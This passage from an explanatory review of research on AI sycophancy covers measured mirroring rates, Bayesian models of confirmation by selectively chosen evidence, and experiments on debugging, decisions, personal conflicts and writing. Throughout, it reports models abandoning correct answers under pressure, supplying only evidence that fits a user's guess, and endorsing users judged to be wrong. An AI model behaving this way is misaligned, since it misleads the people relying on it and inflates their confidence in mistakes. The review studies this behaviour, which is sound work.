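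Length alone can't be the general explanation, though. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long, impersonal conversation about science and mathematics before the question, inappropriate agreement fell by 1.5 points. A profile of the wrong person made little difference. The right profile produced the 7-point rise described earlier when it came directly before the question, but a rise of only 3.9 points when a long scientific conversation came in between.

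The wording of the question also strongly affected how often the models agreed inappropriately. Without any profile, they did so 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Users who are most certain of a mistaken view may therefore be the least likely to hear an objection.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, and neither study used diagnostic cases. A profile noting that a doctor runs an epilepsy clinic might make the AI more likely to suggest a seizure, but these results don't show how large that effect would be.

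### How strongly recent models mirror

Models now differ so much that an average means little. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a matching profile, inappropriate agreement rose by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The contrast between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro on the medical cases is similar. Both comparisons might suggest that mirroring is fading as models improve.

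The October 2026 measurements by Shapira and colleagues don't support such a simple trend. When a user contradicted the model's initial answer without giving a reason, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5, from the same generation, did so 78% of the time. Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. That may well be true on the company's own tests, but an improvement over an older model doesn't imply a low rate. Other recent models also change their answers under pressure, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with its diagnoses when patients pressed it, described earlier. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate facts when users pushed back.

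The user's suggestion was correct on half of the questions, so the figures of 21% and 78% are not error rates. But they can serve as rough mirroring rates in the earlier example of a doctor who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time. With q at 0.7, the pair would be right for about 82.5% of patients at a mirroring rate of 21%, which is still better than the unexposed AI alone, and for about 77% at a rate of 78%, which is worse. Real rates will vary with the task. These questions were multiple-choice, and the model had to reply with a single letter, so it could not explain or hedge.

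Opus 5 adopted suggestions from credible sources, such as an expert or a textbook, only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. For both models, the adoption rate for a user's bare opinion was about four fifths of the rate for a credible source, so Opus 5's low rate of adopting users' opinions doesn't show that it is good at telling sound suggestions from unsound ones. A model like Opus 5 would be less likely to repeat a doctor's mistaken suspicion, but it might also be less likely to accept a specialist's correction.

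## How people weigh an answer that echoes their own

When an AI repeats a doctor's mistaken suspicion, the doctor loses a warning and may also treat the AI's answer as a second opinion, becoming more confident in the mistake.

In the earlier example, a doctor is right for 75% of patients and an unexposed AI is right for 80%, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 92% of the time, so the doctor has good reason to feel more confident. If the AI copies half of the doctor's answers, they are right only 82% of the time when they agree. If it copies every answer, agreement gives the doctor no new information, and the figure is 75%. A doctor who feels 92% sure after every agreement will therefore be overconfident with either copying AI.

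*Correlation neglect* is the mistake of treating two pieces of advice as independent when they rest on the same evidence. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, reviews earlier experiments in which people gained confidence from several agreeing opinions even when these were redundant, and discounted independent opinions that conflicted. Agreement also made people more certain when the advice came from an AI.

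### Why agreeable evidence makes people certain but not right

An AI can echo a user without stating an opinion, by supplying only evidence that fits what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this would affect users who reason perfectly apart from one mistaken assumption. These users believe that the AI's evidence is a fair sample of the world, when the AI has in fact chosen it to fit their guess. The argument has four steps:

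1. A user sees some initial evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀).
2. The user picks one explanation, h*, with a chance equal to its probability, and tells the AI.
3. The AI supplies a new piece of evidence, d₁. An unbiased AI ignores h* and draws d₁ from the real world. A sycophantic AI draws it from p(d | h*), the evidence one would expect if h* were true.
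4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, as though d₁ came from the real world.

With an unbiased AI, the user gradually settles on the explanation that best predicts the real evidence. With a sycophantic AI, the chance of receiving a particular d₁ is the sum of p(d₁ | h*)·p(h* | d₀) over all the guesses the user might have made. That sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when we average over all users:

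average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average belief in each explanation is the same after the exchange as before it, and the same holds for every later exchange.

Suppose 100 doctors each see a similar patient, and all the patients have a heart problem. Each doctor considers a heart problem 60% likely and a seizure 40% likely, so about 60 doctors name a heart problem to the AI and 40 name a seizure. They then ask for one more piece of evidence, of a kind that points to the true condition 80% of the time.

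An unbiased AI gives 80 of the 100 doctors evidence of a heart problem, and the average belief in a heart problem rises from 60% to 74%. A sycophantic AI gives 80 of them evidence for the condition they named. About 56 doctors then receive evidence of a heart problem and become 86% sure of it, while the other 44 receive evidence of a seizure and become 73% sure of that. The average belief in a heart problem stays at 60%, but the doctors are now, on average, 80% sure of whichever condition they favour.

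A user who receives more evidence for the same guess keeps growing more certain of it, although only the original evidence, d₀, provides any information about the real world.

The lack of average progress depends on the second step, in which users name explanations in proportion to their beliefs. If every doctor named the likelier condition, all 100 would say "heart problem", and the average belief in it would rise to 74%. But if they had started by thinking a seizure was 60% likely, the average belief in a heart problem would fall from 40% to 26%. In either case, the sycophantic AI would push the doctors further toward their initial opinion, whether or not it was correct.

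### A number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but the sequence suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by two". Participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 then gave them a new sequence. After three rounds, the researchers compared the groups:

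| How the AI chose new sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

For someone who guessed "increases by two", the confirming AI might offer 8-10-12 and the disconfirming AI 2-8-14. In a fifth group, the AI enthusiastically validated the participants' thinking but had no instructions about sequences. In that group, 11.8% of participants found the rule.

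The clearest result is the gap of 23.6 percentage points in discovery rates between random sequences and the default chatbot (interval 13.2 to 34.0), although this comparison was exploratory. The planned comparisons gave weaker evidence. The 5.7-point difference between disconfirming and confirming sequences was not statistically significant. The 8.2-point difference between disconfirming sequences and the default chatbot was significant only on a one-sided test, and its two-sided interval just includes zero.

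The experiment is therefore good evidence for an AI that ignores the user's guess, but only weak evidence for one that tries to contradict it. One possible reason is that a sequence chosen to break one narrow rule can suggest another. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but fits "increases in equal steps".

The confidence results were clearer. Participants who saw confirming sequences became significantly more confident than those who saw disconfirming ones, including among people who never found the rule (+10.5 against −15.8). The default chatbot raised confidence only slightly. It mainly left people sure of a wrong rule that random sequences would have made them doubt. About 70% of the people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but the group's confidence fell sharply.

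The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence, and Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaves like one told to confirm the user's guess. They support this with equivalence tests, but the test for discovery allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, a margin larger than either group's discovery rate. Similar results also do not prove that the two chatbots chose their sequences in the same way.

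Dropouts may also have affected the results. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If a similar share gave no final rule and all of them would have failed, the discovery rate for random sequences would be about 25%, still well above the rates in the other groups. The task was also brief and abstract, and people may respond differently when they hold a belief strongly.

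Every sequence from the confirming AI was meant to obey the true rule, so checking each one for errors would not have protected participants. The problem was which examples the AI left out.

### Users who suspect the AI

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations to test whether true statements or a warning would protect users. The user starts out undecided on a yes/no question. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two relevant facts and reports on one. Some of the time it makes whatever claim best supports the user's opinion, even a false one. Otherwise it picks a fact at random and reports it truthfully. The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

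When the chatbot was always sycophantic, users who assumed it was impartial were misled in half of the conversations. Even when only 10% of its replies were sycophantic, the risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the risk but didn't remove it, because it could still select the facts that suited the user.

Other simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. They were much harder to mislead, though their risk was still above the baseline when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, they noticed the pattern and discounted what the chatbot told them. They found sycophancy harder to detect when the chatbot could state only true facts.

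Even ideal reasoners are in serious danger mainly when they have a false picture of the chatbot, though the paper's title suggests a more general danger. By a standard result in probability theory, a user who starts undecided and models the chatbot correctly will reach 99% certainty in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the degrees of sycophancy the user considers possible. Real users can't do these calculations, so a warning would probably help them less than it helped the simulated users.

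### Counting shared evidence twice

A user and an AI may also reason from the same evidence without either copying the other, for instance when both read the same electrocardiogram. Kong and colleagues model how a user might combine the two judgments on a yes/no question. Besides each partner's ability, the result depends on three quantities:

- Evidence overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the user already had.
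- *Awareness* is how much of that overlap the user allows for. It runs from 0, which is complete correlation neglect, to 1.
- *Trust*, β, is the weight the user gives the AI's evidence compared with the weight Bayes' rule would give it under the overlap the user perceives. Full trust is β = 1.

The model expresses evidence as log-odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up. A user with complete correlation neglect calculates

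combined evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

The sign of the total gives the user's answer, and its size gives the user's confidence. If the AI's evidence repeats some of the user's own, the user counts that part twice.

Let τ be the strength of a partner's evidence, which is related to accuracy by accuracy = Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. As in the model by Amin and colleagues, a pair with complete neglect beats both partners only if the AI's strength lies between two thresholds. As multiples of the user's strength, they are

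lower threshold = (β + 2λ − 2) / β

upper threshold = (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

When the lower threshold is zero or negative, even a weak AI helps.

Consider a user who is 76% accurate, which corresponds to a strength of 1, and who trusts the AI fully. The thresholds simplify to 2λ − 1 and (1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ). Converted back into accuracy, they give these ranges:

| Evidence overlap | AI accuracy at which the pair beats both partners |
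|---|---|
| 0.25 | Below about 88% |
| 0.5 | Below about 82% |
| 0.75 | Between about 69% and 78% |
| 0.9 | Between about 74% and 77% |
| 1 | None |

At an overlap of 0.5, almost any AI that is not much better than the user is a useful partner, but at 0.9 the AI has to be almost exactly as good as the user to help. A weaker AI still does little harm on questions of this kind. The worst possible partner at an overlap of 0.9 is about 65% accurate, and it lowers the user's accuracy only from 76.0% to 75.1%.

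Lower trust protects the user from double-counting but also makes less use of good advice. With half the trust (β = 0.5), a weak AI does harm only when the overlap exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.5 at full trust. But at an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone outperforms the pair once it is about 80% accurate, instead of 82%. Full trust is therefore not always best for someone who ignores overlap.

### When the AI only repeats the user

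The model by Kong and colleagues covers evidence that both partners have, not opinions that one copies from the other, so applying it to mirroring is an inference. An AI that only repeats the user adds no evidence, so it has an overlap of 1 and the same strength as the user. The two thresholds meet at that point, and the user, the AI and the pair are all 76% accurate.

The user's confidence does change. Someone who is 76% sure has odds of about 3.2 to 1. Counting the same evidence twice squares the odds to about 10 to 1, which makes the user 91% sure. The user gives the same answer as before but sees less reason to order another test or ask a colleague. Whenever the partners are equally strong and both answers are equally likely at the start, correlation neglect affects only the user's confidence, regardless of the overlap.

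Excess confidence can lead to a wrong answer if one answer is much less likely from the start. Suppose 10% of a doctor's patients have a certain condition, and a finding is four times as likely in patients who have it. The finding raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, so the doctor rightly decides against the diagnosis. If the AI repeats the doctor's view that the finding suggests the condition, and the doctor counts this as new, equally strong evidence, the odds rise to 16:9, a probability of 64%, and the doctor makes the diagnosis. When Kong and colleagues extended their analysis to moderately uneven starting odds, the range in which the pair can outperform either partner alone disappeared before the overlap reached 1.

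Double-counting also makes numerical estimates worse, such as a forecast of how many days a patient will stay in hospital. Amin and colleagues studied this case in a forerunner of the same model. Let τ₀, τH and τA be the precision (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, of the user's information and of the AI's information, and let T be their sum. With complete neglect, the expected squared error is

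1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the error the user would have if all information were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If all three precisions are 1, the user's error when working alone is 0.50. An AI that only repeats the user raises it to 0.56, because the user moves the estimate too far from the typical value. With these precisions, no AI can make the pair more accurate than both the user alone and the AI alone once the overlap exceeds 0.75.

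An AI that copies half of a user's answers has an overlap of 1 in those cases and perhaps very little in the rest. A mirroring rate of 50% is therefore different from an overlap of 0.5, and the ranges in the table don't apply to such an AI. The user usually can't tell which answers it copied.

### How much people actually rely on the AI

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a dataset of people answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot. They used 2,199 answers from 315 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered alone and stated their confidence, then worked with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with a chatbot. People with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, significantly below GPT-4o's 88.4% alone. People with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's own 78.7%.

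People gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285, interval 0.246 to 0.322). The estimated overlap between the AI's evidence and their own was also low, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.2, and close to zero in moral reasoning. With so little weight on the AI's evidence, a weak AI would be harmful only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86, even if people ignored the overlap completely.

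People in this dataset lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by double-counting. In a simulation, accuracy rose by 2.6 points when GPT-4o was followed in about 92% of disagreements instead of the actual 70%. The same method lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for Llama, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and spot some of its mistakes, while the simulated rule could not.

The data are also inconsistent with complete correlation neglect. When the researchers set awareness to zero, the model's squared error in fitting people's behaviour was 141 times as large. But they could not measure awareness precisely. One method put it at 0.32 and another at 1, the highest possible value. The first method also gave much higher overlaps (0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama).

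Even the rejection of complete neglect is less direct than it appears. In the model, someone with complete neglect gives their own evidence its full weight, and there is no separate quantity for self-doubt. A person who gave their own answer too little weight could therefore look like someone who had noticed the overlap.

The thresholds under complete neglect therefore describe an extreme case, not how these people behaved. They show which way overlap pushes the result, but they are a poor guide to when a real pair will fail. By a rough calculation from the study's estimates, both AIs were far above the upper threshold, yet people working with Llama did as well as Llama alone. The low overlap also doesn't settle what happens with mirroring, because the preferred estimate compares people's unaided accuracy on each question with the AI's accuracy alone, so it cannot detect any copying of a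 user's opinion.

Distrust of AI and correlation neglect can also occur together. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues studied how radiologists used AI predictions when reading X-rays. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and ignored the dependence between those predictions and their own judgment.

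### How people respond to agreement

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how agreement changes people's confidence. They showed photographs of faces to 377 people, who estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. Participants were then shown an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

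On average, participants moved their estimates 7 percentage points toward the AI's recommendation. The average change was close to zero when the AI agreed with a participant who was already fairly confident, meaning one who gave "over 21" a probability of at least 62% or at most 31%. Estimates moved most when the AI contradicted a confident participant.

This is evidence against the idea that people always take agreement as strong confirmation. If an AI is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent, its agreement should raise a person's estimate from 62% to about 83%, so people who don't change their estimate at all are underreacting. An AI that echoed their views would do little harm to users who respond this weakly. However, the average result doesn't describe everyone, since fewer than half of the participants individually showed a clear point beyond which agreement had no effect.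 The AI also gave only a short verdict, whereas a chatbot can repeat a user's opinion and add new arguments for it.

How an AI presents agreement may therefore matter. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that analysed both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only its overall advice, while others also saw its separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. Showing these assessments made people follow the overall advice more often when the two agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but made no difference when they disagreed.

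The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Outside the experiment, agreement between separate analyses is often informative, so the participants' reaction was not unreasonable. They saw agreement between two parts of one AI, not between the AI and themselves. But the result suggests that an AI may make a user's own idea more convincing by presenting it as the conclusion of several analyses than by simply agreeing.

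## Experiments with assistants that agree with the user

An ideal experiment on agreeable assistants would give people the same problems with an exposed AI and with an unexposed one, and score the person alone, the AI alone and each pair against a known answer. Each of the main experiments so far omits part of this design, usually because it compares a chatbot with a more agreeable version of itself. Their results seem to conflict. In one, novices gained almost nothing from an agreeable chatbot. In another, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot moved away from the view it had mostly supported.

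### Novices with mistaken theories

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a simple model to sort cases into two groups, such as people with high and low incomes. Each contained four planted errors, for example training data in which one group outnumbered the other ten to one. Students had 10–15 minutes per program and used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other.

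Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information. Before either answered, another language model with access to the solutions listed any misconceptions in the student's message. The high-sycophancy chatbot was instructed to support the student's beliefs. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no extra instruction, and the list was enough to make it correct most of the misconceptions.

To check the match, the researchers tested both chatbots on 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 that did not. On questions with a misconception, an AI judge found the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating 90% of the time and more accurate only 23% of the time. On the others, the judge found no significant difference in validation or accuracy, although a human annotator who checked a small sample still thought the high-sycophancy chatbot was more validating. The two chatbots also scored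 almost the same on general computer science questions. The experiment therefore mostly isolates the effect of sycophancy when a user has a mistaken belief.

The researchers measured each repaired model by its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On their scale, 0% is the faulty program and 100% is a version with all the errors fixed. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 5% with the high-sycophancy one. The 5% result was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made their model worse.

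Students stated misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to a similar degree. However, acting on unhelpful advice took up 47.4% of the work with the high-sycophancy chatbot, compared with 3% with the other.

Before and after each session, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their confidence moved toward the truth with the low-sycophancy chatbot, especially where they had started out wrong, but not with the high-sycophancy one. The estimated gap between the two chatbots was about 22 points, though it was much smaller among students who used chatbots heavily in daily life. The number of statements students judged correctly did not differ significantly, so the chatbots mainly affected how sure they were.

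Most students didn't notice that one chatbot was more sycophantic than the other. In interviews, 12 of the 24 saw no difference between them, and another five mentioned only differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. Some blamed their own questions for the poor answers. Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but credited the low-sycophancy one with more alternative ideas. One student rejected a correct warning from the low-sycophancy chatbot and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of that warning.

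The experiment had a clear standard of correctness, but every student worked with a chatbot, so it can't show whether the agreeable chatbot was worse than no help. The low-sycophancy chatbot was also exposed to the student's views, since it read everything the student wrote. That chatbot had a list of misconceptions drawn up with the answer key, whereas an ordinary chatbot would have to find the mistakes itself.

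Bo and colleagues also had students write down their theories first and encouraged them to ask the chatbot about them. In pilot sessions, people had asked open-ended questions, such as what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots had behaved alike. The 44-point gap is therefore an estimate of the harm from agreement when the user states a mistaken theory and the AI has the means to correct it. The average harm across ordinary conversations is probably much lower.

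### Thirty decisions and an unexpected result

A much larger experiment points the other way. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30, ranging from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. The 30 tasks were all but one of those in an earlier study, so the researchers had little room to select tasks that suited a particular result.

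After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending a stranger a little money or a lot. For each task, they were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, or to talk first with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Both chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and conversations lasted about three minutes. The suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

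The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when the participant leaned toward the side it supported. It was also fairly typical. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, though about three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot.

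To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers compared people who leaned up, toward a higher number or a larger amount, with people who leaned down. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. If agreement had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, that gap would have grown. Instead, the ordinary chatbot lowered the decisions of those who leaned up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the decisions of those who leaned down by 0.103:

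change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth (interval for the change roughly 0.15 to 0.28 standard deviations). Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that it would grow.

The result doesn't depend on a few unusual tasks. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the only one with even marginal evidence of a larger gap asked what people would pay for coffee. However, three tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their answer had to switch to the opposite one, and even random changes would shrink the gap. When the researchers measured participants' certainty in those three tasks instead of their choices, the overall effect fell to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

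The second chatbot was more sycophantic and had a weaker effect. It supported the participant's leaning with 77% of its arguments, and the gap in decisions shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero. The extra agreement therefore influenced participants, but even this chatbot did not widen the gap.

Compared with people who had no chatbot, those who talked to the more sycophantic one became more confident that the side they already favoured was right. By this measure, the two groups moved 0.12 standard deviations further apart. The earlier calculations predict this pattern for an AI that only repeats the user.

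Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer. On these, the ordinary chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. This benefit is small next to the 0.53 standard deviations by which generative AI improved people's performance in the meta-analysis described at the start, although the measures differ.

The more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by 0.10 standard deviations in a simple comparison. Adjusting for differences between tasks and between people shrank the reduction to 0.04, which was no longer significant. The two chatbots did not differ significantly in either analysis, so the experiment does not show how much the extra agreement reduced accuracy. Participants became about equally certain of their answers with both chatbots.

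Conlon and Schwardmann thus had the human baseline that the debugging experiment lacked. They did not report how well the chatbots did on the seven tasks alone, or how well people did with a chatbot that hadn't been told which way they leaned. Someone whose tax estimate improved after the conversation might have done better still by asking the chatbot for a figure and copying it.

### Conviction in personal conflicts

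The best-known experiments on sycophancy measure something other than complementarity. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared how often 11 models and people endorsed what a user had done. The models' endorsement rate was 49 percentage points higher on average. On general requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the rates for individual models were 38 to 55 points higher, according to The Decoder. The models also endorsed 51% of actions in disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

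The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more.

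These results show that approval affects conviction, but they don't measure joint accuracy. There was no independent verdict on the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who became more convinced may have been right. The other two experiments come closer to measuring accuracy, because they used written disputes in which participants took the place of someone the Reddit community had blamed. Approval moved participants away from that verdict by 1.6 to 2.1 points. But a crowd's moral judgment is a weaker standard than a diagnosis confirmed by a test, and the experiments had no group that judged the disputes without any reply.

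The comparison also makes it hard to tell whether approval raised people's conviction, disapproval lowered it, or both. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

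In *What's the Difference?*, participants diagnosed themselves before hearing an AI's recommendation, and they switched to its diagnosis in 148 of the 324 trials where it contradicted them. Those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, while those who kept their own lost some confidence. Both changes were smaller than the rise in confidence after the AI agreed. That rise contrasts with the face-judging experiment described earlier, in which agreement had little effect on people who were already fairly confident. Neither result shows whether people changed their minds in the right cases.

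### A writing task where agreement made no difference

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The objective version was told to put accuracy before agreement, the default version had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right on 81.9% of questions, the default on 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one on 8.7%. On a separate test in which no user gave an opinion, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

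These large differences did not carry over to a practical task. The researchers asked 198 people to write two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, then revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The adjusted final scores for the three other versions were within 0.05 points of the default's, and the intervals rule out differences much larger than 0.2.

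People writing an easy email have few mistaken beliefs for a chatbot to endorse, so this was a weak test of how much harm agreement does. The first drafts show how well people wrote alone, but nobody revised an email without feedback, so part of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. An AI graded the emails and may have missed differences that a human reader would notice.

### Why the results differ

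The experiments made different comparisons:

| Experiment | People without AI | AI that had not seen the user's view | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (Bo and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Thirty decisions (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Yes | No | In 7 tasks |
| Personal conflicts (Cheng and colleagues) | No | No | No, but a crowd's verdict in two of three experiments |
| Emails (Naveed and Fain) | First drafts only | No | A grading scale |

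None of these experiments can show whether people would have done better with an AI that had not seen their views. The clinician trial scored such an AI but did not vary how agreeable it was. The number-rule experiment came closest to a direct comparison because its preset sequences, which helped people most, did not depend on the participant's guess.

Differences in what users told the AI explain some of the conflict. A participant who leans toward a high tax estimate hasn't named a figure, so a chatbot can sympathise with the leaning and still supply the right number. A student who blames the wrong part of a program has given a specific diagnosis, and a chatbot that supports it leaves the real error in place. The doctor who suspects a seizure has also given a specific diagnosis. For this kind of user, the debugging experiment is the better guide, even though it was much smaller.

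Agreeable chatbots can also pass on useful information. In the conversations that Conlon and Schwardmann analysed, the gap between the two groups shrank more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts or gave a number close to the correct answer. Flattery was the weakest predictor of the effect on decisions, and the share of supporting arguments was the strongest. Cheng and colleagues found that when the message was the same, people's conviction did not depend on whether the style was warm or neutral. Both results suggest that a friendly tone matters less than which facts and arguments the chatbot leaves out.

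A chatbot whose arguments mostly supported people's leanings moved them the other way, which is still puzzling. The researchers found no sign that opposing arguments carried more weight because people hadn't already thought of them. Their preferred explanation is that people expect chatbots to agree with them and adjust for it. Someone who expects six out of ten arguments to support their leaning learns little from hearing six. Hearing eight would strengthen that leaning, and hearing four would weaken it.

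People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than others did (0.26 against 0.10 standard deviations), and heavy chatbot users were harmed less in the debugging experiment. Both results fit this explanation, but neither experiment assigned experience at random, and frequent users may differ in other ways. Most of the students used chatbots every day, yet most failed to notice which one was agreeing with their mistakes. Allowing for an average amount of agreement would not help them much with an assistant that agreed more than usual.

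People can move away from their first leaning without becoming more accurate. Suppose people who lean up would estimate 60, people who lean down would estimate 40, and a conversation moves them to 58 and 42. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 to 16, whatever the right answer is. If the right answer is 50, both groups improve and the average error falls from 10 to 8. If it is 70, the first group gets worse by 2, the second improves by 2, and the average error stays at 20.

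People became more accurate on the seven tasks with correct answers. On the other 23, most of which depended on preferences or values, a smaller gap could mean that people had considered more arguments, or just that the chatbot had nudged everyone toward a conventional choice. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary agreeable chatbots don't generally push people to extremes, but weaker evidence about how much they could improve accuracy if they agreed less.

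### Whether users prefer agreement

Several experiments found that people prefer agreeable assistants, which gives developers a reason to supply them. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

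Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for the less sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although this difference was only marginally significant. For a small share of participants, this choice determined which chatbot they talked to later.

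These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann made an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared approval with outright disapproval. Naveed and Fain tested both kinds of change in policy discussions with 200 people. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default on any of these measures.

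An experiment by Hall and Hart, as summarized by Lee (2026) in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, fits the same pattern. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating, a challenging or a default chatbot. People liked the validating chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Developers may therefore gain little by making their chatbots more agreeable, but they risk lower ratings if they make them less so. That would help explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend in sycophancy across models released since 2024. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so users may have disliked how it expressed disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. In the debugging experiment, the low-sycophancy chatbot corrected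 students without being instructed to be critical, and they liked it as much as the other chatbot.

Users' ratings are also a poor guide to whether an assistant agrees too much. People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than chatbots designed not to be. But those chatbots also differed in how fawning and excitable they were, and they discussed personal and moral questions. The students debugging a program had fewer such cues, and they would have had to know that their own theory was wrong to recognise the agreement as a fault.

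## Workflows that keep the AI's answer independent

Hospitals can prevent mirroring with any model by controlling when the doctor and the AI see each other's answers, because an AI cannot copy an opinion it has not seen.

### Who sees whose answer

There are four possible arrangements, depending on what each partner has seen before settling on an answer:

| Arrangement | How errors can spread | Typical use |
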